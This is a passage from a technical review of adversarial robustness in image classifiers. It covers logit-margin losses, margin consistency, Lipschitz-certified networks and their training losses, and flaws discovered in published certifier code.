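L-Softmax improved robustness on the digits, so a margin loss can help even when nothing controls the gradients directly, though the gradient penalty helped much more. Liu and Chan's CIFAR-10 comparison, in which L-Softmax brought no benefit, means little because training converged only when they set the margin parameter to 1. The parameter multiplies an angle, so at 1 the loss is essentially ordinary cross-entropy.

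A large average effective margin does not guarantee a good classifier either. The highest value for any of the digit networks, 3.21, came from an L-Softmax network trained with such strong weight decay that it classified only 17.8% of the test pictures correctly.

These small networks were tested only with projected gradient descent, which can miss weaknesses. Liu and Chan used AutoAttack on a much larger network for CIFAR-10 and found modest gains. An approximate version of the penalty raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 50.3% to 52.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.7%. It also raised the robust accuracy of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability, from 52.2% to 52.7%. Fixing the lengths of the features and weights in the last layer, so that the network can't inflate its logits there, brought the robust accuracy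 of adversarial training to 51.9%. Preventing rescaling seems to help, but most of the robustness of these networks comes from training on attacked pictures.

Khazem combines a squared hinge on the logit margin with a penalty on how much the predicted probabilities change when the picture is slightly noisy or blurred. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1%, and its average accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures from 39.9% to 43.5%. Khazem designed the method to resist such corruptions, not attacks. The paper acknowledges that a classifier whose predictions are stable under random noise can still be sensitive to changes in the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for.

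### Robust networks have smaller gaps

In 2021 Seguin and colleagues found that adversarial training produces narrow gaps, the opposite of what we would expect if wide gaps made networks robust. They trained ResNet-18 networks with ordinary and with adversarial training, using three random seeds. They measured robust accuracy with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, after checking on a few networks that all four gave similar results.

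On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained networks had 74.0% and 41.5%. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary networks had 76.1% and 0%, and the adversarially trained networks had 49.1% and 19.3%. The adversarially trained networks had much smaller gaps between their top two scores, with a peak at zero and few gaps above five.

Within a robust network, however, pictures with larger gaps were far more likely to be classified correctly under attack. Part of this pattern may come from ordinary mistakes, because a picture that the network gets wrong even before the attack counts as a failure. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test pictures were misclassified in this way, and many of them probably had small gaps. The rest of the pattern still needs an explanation, because it seems to contradict the finding that robust networks have smaller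 gaps than other networks.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, had already noticed the smaller gaps and supplied most of the answer. For an ℓ∞ attack that turns class y into class j, they write the usual estimate of the distance to the boundary as

ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

A network can increase this ratio by widening the gap in the numerator, shrinking the gradients in the denominator, or aligning the two gradients so that any change that lowers the correct logit also lowers the rival's. When Shafahi and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio on MNIST, they found that adversarial training had reduced the gap but had reduced the gradients far more, so the ratio rose.

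The gap shrinks because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and attacks cause mistakes during training. With two classes, a network that is right 99% of the time minimises its average loss with a gap of log(99/1), or 4.6. If attacks cut its accuracy to 70%, the gap that minimises the loss is log(70/30), or 0.85.

Some invented numbers show how both of the findings can hold. Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 10 on some picture and a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 1,000. The estimated distance to the boundary is 0.01, or about 2.6/255. A robust network has a gap of only 2 on the same picture, but a gradient of 40, which gives 12.8/255. On a second picture the robust network has a gap of 1 and again a gradient of 40, which gives 6.4/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 would be expected to fool the ordinary network on the first picture and the robust network on the second. Between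 the two networks, the difference in gradients outweighs the difference in gaps. Within the robust network the gradients are similar, so the gap decides. (They need not be equal. Seguin and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that attacks move the logits more on pictures with large gaps, which would offset part of the advantage.)

Shafahi and colleagues used the estimate to predict the share of test pictures that would survive an attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it predicted 55.0%, and accuracy under the attacks in their comparison was 55.6% to 56.2%. The match is impressive, but those attacks must have been fairly weak, since the paper reports about 47% for adversarial training under iterative attacks. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with the much larger budget of 0.3, the estimate predicted 56.7% but measured accuracy was about 95%, because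 the gradient at the starting picture is a poor guide over such a distance.

### Copying the small gaps does not copy the robustness

Shafahi and colleagues then asked whether training a network to have smaller gaps, without using any attacks in training, would make it robust. They tried two methods. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class, for example from 100% to 91% with ten classes, and splits the rest among the other classes. Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the overall size of the logits.

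Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing worked on its own. On MNIST, label smoothing made the network slightly less robust because the gap collapsed along with the gradients. A network trained with strong logit squeezing had 64.1% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent. When Shafahi and colleagues also added random noise to the training images, a squeezed network reached 97.2% clean and 76.1% robust accuracy. The combination shrank the gradients and widened the gap, despite the penalty on large logits. Noise alone gave a smaller improvement, which came mostly from wider gaps. Widening the gap can therefore help when the gradients don't grow with it.

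On CIFAR-10, they reported about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks for the two methods with noise, slightly more than for adversarial training. That claim is doubtful, because Seguin and colleagues cite studies that question logit squeezing and others in which label smoothing distorted the gradients the attacks used and protected against only a few attacks. Large logits can also make an attack less effective, so both narrow and wide gaps can distort the measurement of robustness.

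Seguin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the size of the gap is not what makes a classifier harder to fool. They trained student networks on clean CIFAR-10 images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher. In some runs they first rearranged the teacher's logits among the classes.

| Logits that the student learned to reproduce | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
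| The teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit left in place, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong predictions corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The teacher's values, in an ordinary network's order of classes | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Rearranging a set of numbers doesn't change the difference between the two largest, so all four students had the same target gap for each training picture. But their robust accuracies ranged from 30.4% down to zero. Their robustness depended on information about which classes the robust teacher scored as similar, including when its top class was wrong. The teacher misclassified about a fifth of its training pictures, and correcting those predictions removed nearly all the robustness that remained after the shuffling.

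Small gaps do not seem to be necessary for robustness either. Late in adversarial training, the network stayed robust even though its gaps became large on the training pictures, while remaining small on test pictures. A student network that learned from a teacher at this late stage did not become robust. The student saw only training pictures, and Seguin and colleagues suspect that the large gaps on those pictures no longer carried the useful information.

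### When does the gap put pictures in the right order?

Even if gaps are a poor guide to which of two networks is more robust, they may still help predict which pictures a given network is likely to get wrong under attack. That would be useful because computing a gap takes one run of the network and an attack takes many. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if, for any two pictures, the one with the larger gap also has the larger input margin. They measure the gap from the predicted class, so it is the top-two gap. Scaling all the logits doesn't affect margin consistency because it doesn't change how the pictures are ordered by gap.

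They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for using the gap to detect vulnerable pictures. If it holds, then for every perturbation budget some threshold on the gap separates the pictures an attacker can flip from the safe ones. It fails if, for example, one picture has a gap of 3 and an input margin of 4/255, while another has a gap of 2 and an input margin of 10/255. At a budget of 8/255, only the first is vulnerable, but any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

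Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues measure how closely with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of 0.75 means the two orderings agree on 87.5% of pairs. The input margins came from an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, so they are upper estimates.

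The value of τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of 19 robust networks for CIFAR-10, between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 for CIFAR-100, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five for ImageNet. For one of the better CIFAR-10 networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the pictures vulnerable at 8/255 wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. In most cases, a threshold chosen by attacking 500 random pictures gave a fairly close estimate of the robust accuracy on all 10,000.

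The two exceptions had a τ of 0.28 and 0.43, and a threshold that caught 95% of their vulnerable pictures also flagged about 83% of the safe ones. Both came from methods, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, that try to enlarge the input margin itself. The network from Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the comparison, so lack of robustness doesn't explain the low τ values. Correcting for uneven spacing between the classes in the last layer raised the two values only to 0.32 and 0.45, so that isn't the reason either.

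This may be because these methods move the boundary away from each picture without requiring the gap to grow at the same rate everywhere. Two networks are too few to confirm this explanation, and an ℓ2 version of the network from Ding and colleagues had a τ of 0.66. But the exceptions show that a network can have large input margins even if we can't tell from its gaps which pictures have them.

Both networks still contained information about the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 examples to predict the input margin from the features in the second-to-last layer. Its predictions correlated with the measured input margins at τ = 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.28 and 0.43 for the gap.

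Limiting how fast the outputs can change does not ensure margin consistency. If the gap can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, a picture with an input margin of 1 may have a gap of 0.9 while one with an input margin of 2 has a gap of 0.5. Both satisfy the limit, but the picture with the larger gap has the smaller input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. They also warn that very long training may destroy it by pulling the features of each class towards a single point. A loss that pushed every picture to the same target gap might do similar damage, since equal gaps cannot be used to rank pictures, but this is an inference that their experiments did not test.

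All of these networks were trained to be robust. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because nearly every picture is vulnerable in them, which leaves little to rank.

Later work has applied the idea more than it has tested it. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, apply it to microscope slides of lung tumours and report a τ of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These values describe the agreement between the network's features and its logits. They do not compare the gap with a measured input margin, so they are not direct evidence about attacks. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training methods use the logit margin to choose which pictures to attack.

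*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) comes closer to a test. Across 84 image classifiers, the pictures whose predictions flipped under perturbation were mostly those with small margins. How far the logits moved was almost uncorrelated with the margin (−0.02 for the convolutional networks). When the logits move about as far on confident pictures as on doubtful ones, the doubtful ones flip first, so the margin should rank pictures well by how easily they flip. But a picture can keep its prediction under a given set of perturbations and still have an adversarial example nearby.

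### When the gradient at the picture is misleading

Dividing the gap by the gradient removes the scale, but both numbers describe the network at a single point. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured what this leaves out. They express everything in units of the largest drop in the logit margin that the gradient predicts for the attacker's budget. In these units, the margin that remains after an attack is

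m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

Here λ is the margin on the clean picture, and the gradient predicts that the picture survives the attack if λ is above 1. The shortfall κ is how much less damage a single step does than predicted. The drift ρ is the extra damage that repeated steps do by following the gradient as it changes. A picture with λ = 1.5, κ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4 survives, with a remaining margin of 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3. If a longer attack raises ρ to 0.9, the remaining margin drops to −0.2 and the classifier's prediction changes, although the gap and gradient on the clean picture are the same as before.

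Huang and colleagues attacked 42 pretrained image networks, each with a new linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified pictures survived ten steps of projected gradient descent, but only 8.4% survived 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by just 2.0 percentage points between ten and 200 steps. Across the networks, the survival rate after ten steps had almost no rank correlation with this later drop (−0.006). Drift is the extra damage divided by the gradient's prediction, and its median after ten steps had a correlation of 0.811 with the drop. When they divided the extra damage by the clean margin instead, the correlation was only 0.488.

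The same difference appears between pictures within one network, DeiT3 ViT-B/16. The comparison covered pictures with λ between 1 and 4 for which ten steps did almost exactly the damage that the gradient predicted. When a single step also matched the prediction, 91.7% of the pictures survived 200 steps. When the single step fell well short and the repeated steps made up the rest, only 33.3% survived.

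## When does a wider gap guarantee that an input cannot be flipped?

Dividing the gap by the gradient gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary, because the gradient can grow as an attack moves away from the original picture. A Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because it limits how fast the logits can change anywhere. A network f has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm if, for every picture x and every perturbation δ,

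‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

where f(x) is the list of all the logits. When L is known, a wide enough gap between the top two logits proves that no attack within a certain distance can change the prediction.

### The certificate and its proof

The guarantee is that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

radius = top-two gap / (√2·L)

changes the predicted class.

To change a prediction of class y, an attacker must reduce y's lead over some other class j to zero. That lead, z_y − z_j, is the dot product of the logits with a vector of length √2 that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so moving the logits by a distance r changes the lead by at most √2·r. A perturbation δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it reduces each lead by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The smallest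 lead is the top-two gap. As long as √2·L‖δ‖₂ is below this gap, every lead remains positive and the prediction does not change.

The √2 appears because an attacker can close the gap from both sides. The shortest way to close a gap of 0.5 is to lower the leading logit by 0.25 and raise the runner-up's by 0.25, which moves the logits by √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.354. If L is 1, the picture must move at least as far as the logits do, so a gap of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.354. Research on these networks commonly uses a budget of 36/255, or about 0.141, and certifying that radius requires a gap of about 0.2.

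Scaling up all the logits raises L and the gap by the same factor, so the radius does not change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, with L measured in that norm, the √2 becomes 2.

A certifier can often guarantee a larger radius by treating each pair of classes separately. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, bound how fast the difference between each pair of logits can change. They multiply the Lipschitz bounds of all the layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. Suppose a two-class network has a combined bound of 1 for the earlier layers, and its last-layer weight vectors have length 1 and point 60 degrees apart. Their difference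 also has length 1, so a gap of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.5. The general formula would certify only 0.289, because the last layer as a whole has a Lipschitz constant of 1.22.

### Keeping the constant at 1

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable in general, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1.

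The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4, so the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. Designers therefore favour orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector. A stack of orthogonal layers also preserves length, so its true constant and the product are both 1.

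Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain such layers. A penalty during training can push the weights towards orthogonality, though it doesn't guarantee that they get there. Another method calculates the weights from unrestricted parameters through a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

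W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and V is a matrix of free parameters with independent columns. If V has only one column, W is a mirror reflection that reverses the direction of V and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead start from orthogonal matrices and change the training step so that they stay orthogonal, apart from small numerical errors.

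The other parts of the network must also be chosen carefully. Many designs replace ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and keeps them all. Standard attention layers, the core of most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Losses for networks with a known constant

A network with a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 can still have gaps too small to give useful certificates. Cross-entropy can't be relied on to widen them, because Soudry and colleagues' proof that it leads to a maximum margin depends on the weights growing without limit. A fixed Lipschitz constant rules out that growth, so the size of the gaps depends on how the loss behaves at the modest margins the network can reach.

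A test picture counts towards certified accuracy at budget ε when its logit margin m exceeds √2·L·ε. The hinge loss can use this required gap as its target:

hinge = max(0, √2·L·ε − m)

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the loss reaches zero at a margin of 0.2.

Certificate regularisation has no target. It subtracts a reward for the margin from cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy − γ·max(m, 0)

where γ sets the strength of the reward. The reward applies only to correctly classified pictures, so the gradient jumps when a picture crosses the boundary. With two classes and γ = 0.5, the gradient on the correct logit has a size of 0.5 just before the crossing and 1.0 just after it. Lai and colleagues blame this jump for unstable training. They also object that the gradient tends to infinity as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. That is true of the gradient with respect to the probability,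 but with respect to the logits the reward's gradient stays at γ. The real difficulty is that it doesn't fade, so pictures with large margins keep influencing training as much as those that have only just become correct.

A smoother method subtracts an offset s from the correct logit, as in the offset softmax described earlier, and divides all the logits by a temperature t:

loss = t·log [ 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp((s − (z_y − z_j)) / t) ]

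Brau and colleagues give √2·L·ε as a typical offset. As the temperature t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge with target s, and the runner-up is the only rival class that affects it. At very high temperatures, the loss falls almost linearly as the correct class's average lead over its rivals grows. With two classes and an offset of 0.2, a picture with a margin of 1.0 has a gradient of 0.04 on the correct logit at t = 0.25, but 0.31 at t = 1. A higher temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already large, which raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

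GloRo turns certification itself into a classification problem by adding an extra class, which means "not certified". Its logit is

z_extra = runner-up's logit + √2·L·ε

and the network trains with cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one. If cat has a logit of 0.9 and dog has 0.8, the extra class gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and wins, so the network abstains. If the cat logit rises to 1.1, cat wins and the prediction is certified. Because L appears in the formula and GloRo doesn't fix it in advance, training can lower the loss either by widening the gap or by reducing L.

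A later loss, EMMA, also adjusts the logits of the wrong classes before applying cross-entropy, but recalculates the adjustments for each picture. According to Brau and colleagues, the adjustments depend on the current runner-up, so the loss requires a large radius against the class that is close rather than equally against all classes.

Logit annealing, the loss that Lai and colleagues propose, combines an offset and a temperature with a factor that reduces the influence of pictures with large margins:

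loss = −T·(1 − p)^β·log p

Here p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its logit and dividing all the logits by T. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. Despite the name, nothing in the formula changes with time. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as a picture's margin grows.

The table compares the size of the gradient on the correct logit for two classes. The hinge and offset losses have a target of 0.2, the offset loss also uses t = 0.25, and certificate regularisation uses γ = 0.5.

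| Loss | Margin −0.5 (wrong) | Margin 0.1 (right, uncertified at 36/255) | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate regularisation | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Offset and temperature | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Logit annealing | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The gradient of certificate regularisation is almost the same at a margin of 2 as at a margin of −0.5, where the picture is misclassified. Logit annealing still has an effect at margins well above the required gap of 0.2, but almost none once the margin reaches 2.

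Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, point out that a large L does no harm if the gap grows with it. They argue that losses such as GloRo's reduce L so far that the decision boundary becomes too smooth to follow the data. Their loss divides the logits by L to measure margins as distances in the input, then scales the result to suit the budget. For a budget of 0.15 and their strictest illustrated setting, the scaled output can change by up to 46 per unit of input distance. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, their loss classified and certified every point at the true margin, whereas GloRo's left some points too close to the boundary.

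This is compatible with building networks that have L = 1. Dividing such a network's logits by a temperature of 0.25 gives outputs with L = 4 and leaves every certified radius unchanged. A boundary can be too smooth when L is low relative to the scale on which the loss operates. Losch and colleagues found that changing the temperature had no such effect without their calibration, perhaps because a network whose L is free to vary can cancel the temperature by rescaling its logits.

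### Why every margin cannot grow at once

With a fixed Lipschitz constant, pictures compete for margin. Take two correctly classified pictures from different classes, at a distance d from each other. At the first picture, its class leads the other by at least the first margin, m₁. At the second picture, it trails by at least m₂. The lead must therefore change by at least m₁ + m₂ between them, and by the inequality behind the certificate it can change by at most √2·L·d:

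m₁ + m₂ ≤ √2·L·d

If L = 1 and the pictures are 1.0 apart, the two margins can total at most 1.41. If one margin is 1.2, the other can be at most 0.21.

Lai and colleagues make a statistical argument about whole datasets. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Give each of n training examples a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, find the function h in the family H whose outputs agree best with those signs, and average over all choices of signs:

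R(H) = average over signs of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

A family that can fit any random pattern has a high complexity. Theirs consists of the losses that the possible networks would have on each example, using the ramp loss. This loss is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to a target τ, and stays at 0 after that. They prove that, with probability 1 − η,

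average training ramp loss ≥ P_error − 2R − 3√(ln(1/η) / (2n))

where P_error is the chance that the network misclassifies a new picture.

The proof rearranges a standard result that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. A network with little capacity to memorise performs about equally well on both, so if it gets many new pictures wrong, it must have small or negative margins on many of its training pictures. Suppose a network misclassifies 45% of new pictures, R is 0.05, n is 50,000 and η is 1%. The average training ramp loss must then be at least 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.33. The loss would be zero if every training picture had reached the target margin, so some of them must have fallen short of it.

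Another inequality in the paper links R to L by limiting R to L/τ times the average length of the input vectors. Reducing L lowers this limit, and the paper concludes that networks with small L cannot enlarge margins indefinitely. But the inequality is too loose to give a useful number. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7. For inputs of that length, with L = 1 and τ = 2, the limit on R is almost 14, and the guaranteed minimum for the ramp loss is far below zero. The argument supports the idea of a trade-off between pictures, but it cannot predict how large a real network's margins will be.

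In the trained networks, no training picture had a margin above 2.0, even with a larger γ, which rewards large margins more strongly. Logit annealing follows from this because, if margins that are already large are unlikely to increase further, training should concentrate on the other pictures.

### How much the loss contributes

Lai and colleagues compared the certified radii that three losses produced on CIFAR-100.

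| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.2577 | 0.0732 | 1.2114 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation | 0.2750 | 0.1000 | 1.4843 |
| Logit annealing | 0.2840 | 0.0797 | 1.0539 |

Certificate regularisation raised the median by 7%, but it raised the variance by 37%. Positive skewness means that a few pictures have much larger radii than the rest, and this loss made that tail longer. Logit annealing raised the median by 10% and the variance by only 9%, with less skewness than either alternative. It also gave the highest certified accuracy at radii from 0 to 0.6. This is the pattern to expect if annealing shifts margin from the safest pictures to the others. (The medians appear to cover only correctly classified pictures. Networks of this kind get about half of CIFAR-100 wrong, so counting those errors as zero would bring the median close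 to zero.)

They also compared cross-entropy with logit annealing by training a ten-layer network with each on three datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Data and loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
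| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100, logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Certified accuracy rose at every radius, but this comparison doesn't isolate the annealing factor, because plain cross-entropy also lacks the offset and the temperature. The benefit was less consistent in BRONet, the paper's larger design. On CIFAR-10, adding logit annealing to the medium-sized version raised certified accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7% at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255.

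The ImageNet experiments started from an earlier network, LiResNet, and added three changes one at a time: the new loss, a pooling step that preserves length, and the orthogonal layers.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| With logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
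| With new pooling as well | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| With orthogonal layers as well | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The loss accounts for 1.8 of the 2.7 points gained at a radius of 108/255, but only 0.5 of the 2.0 points gained in clean accuracy. These shares might have been somewhat different if the changes had been made in another order. Still, the loss clearly helped on ImageNet, most of all at the largest radius.

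Larger networks have since brought bigger gains without a new loss. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with EMMA, a 2023 loss. On ImageNet, their version with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 49.3% and 37.6% for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius and set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius.

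These results qualify the capacity argument, because they imply that the constant L was not the only limit on the margins of earlier networks. All the LipNeXt networks have L = 1, yet making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. This is consistent with the theorem, because L sets only an upper limit on complexity, and a small network may fall well below it.

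However, more capacity doesn't always produce larger radii on unseen images. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but cut certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding computer-generated training images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. They did not train LipNeXt with logit annealing, so it is unclear whether a better training loss would help much at this size.

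### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies only to one norm and one radius. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is much smaller than the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because spread evenly over 3,072 colour values it allows a change of only about 0.65/255 in each. Lai and colleagues used AutoAttack on a BRONet with 81.6% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 68.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and to 21.0% at 8/255.

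Keeping L small directly in the ℓ∞ norm is harder. Zhang and colleagues study networks made of linear layers and operations that act on each value separately, with each layer's constant limited to 1. They prove that for simple logical rules on d on-or-off inputs, such as "all inputs are on", there are datasets on which these networks cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d), while other functions with the same constant can certify 1/2. For example, the absolute values of a single linear unit's weights can add up to at most 1, so if the unit treats all inputs equally, switching one off changes its output by only 1/d, whereas taking the minimum of the inputs would change the output by 1. Networks that can sort their inputs or take maxima therefore avoid this limit.

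Another approach calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer, given all the pictures that an ℓ∞ attacker could produce, instead of using a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) applies cross-entropy to the resulting worst-case logit differences and combines this with training on attacked pictures.

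Certificates can also be much smaller than the true input margin, because L covers the steepest change anywhere in the input space. For a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 was 40.4%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.6%. For the difference, about 22% of pictures, the attack found no error but the certificate was too small to rule one out.

A certified prediction can also be wrong, or be based on the wrong part of the picture. If L were 1, the daylight and dusk photographs of a cat from the earlier example would both have a certified radius of 0.71, even though the network labels the dusk photograph "dog".

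The top-two gap is nevertheless enough to detect attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that an input that an attacker has flipped within the budget must lie close to the decision boundary. If its gap were above √2·L·ε, the certificate would guarantee the same prediction for the original picture, so the attacker could not have flipped it. Refusing every input with a smaller gap therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also refuses harmless inputs with small gaps. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they replaced the unknown L with a local estimate. Their detectors rejected every successful attack they tested, but had a formal guarantee for only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

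### When the certifier is wrong

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the software that computes certificates can contain errors. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published code for GloRo. To exploit one, they trained an ordinary network to 98.45% accuracy on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the code calculate a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test pictures were classified correctly and certified at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified pictures.

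Another bug made the code certify, at any radius, any input whose logits were all equal, although a gap of zero should give a radius of zero. An attacker who knew the network's weights could find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining flaw came from rounding, which could make the calculated constant exactly zero when the weights were tiny.

Even without bugs, the usual way of calculating L can give radii that are too large. Power iteration repeatedly applies a layer's weights to a vector to find the direction they stretch most, and its estimate approaches the true constant from below. For example, suppose a layer doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, so its constant is 2. If the starting vector has equal coordinates, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Stopping at the first would make the certified radius 26% too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use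 Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. For the same layer it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, so stopping early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74% of the test pictures at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code, so sound calculation barely reduced the number of certified pictures. But calculating good limits for a small CIFAR-10 network took hours, and the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Some rounding problems also remain outside the part they verified.

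Numerical errors also matter for networks designed to have L = 1. Lai and colleagues report that one earlier method for building orthogonal layers can produce layers that are not orthogonal, because its repeated approximation breaks down for some weights. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and an approximate update, and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues therefore warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Small errors can add up. If each of 32 layers stretched vectors by 1% more than assumed, the true constant could be as high as 1.37, and a stated radius of 0.141 would guarantee only 0.103.

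## What happens when the gap is widened on attacked inputs?

Adversarial training normally applies cross-entropy to the attacked pictures. Training can instead reward a wider margin in two ways. One lets the attacker use the whole budget ε and rewards the logit margin left at the attacked picture. The other looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary and rewards its distance from the original picture, which is the input margin.

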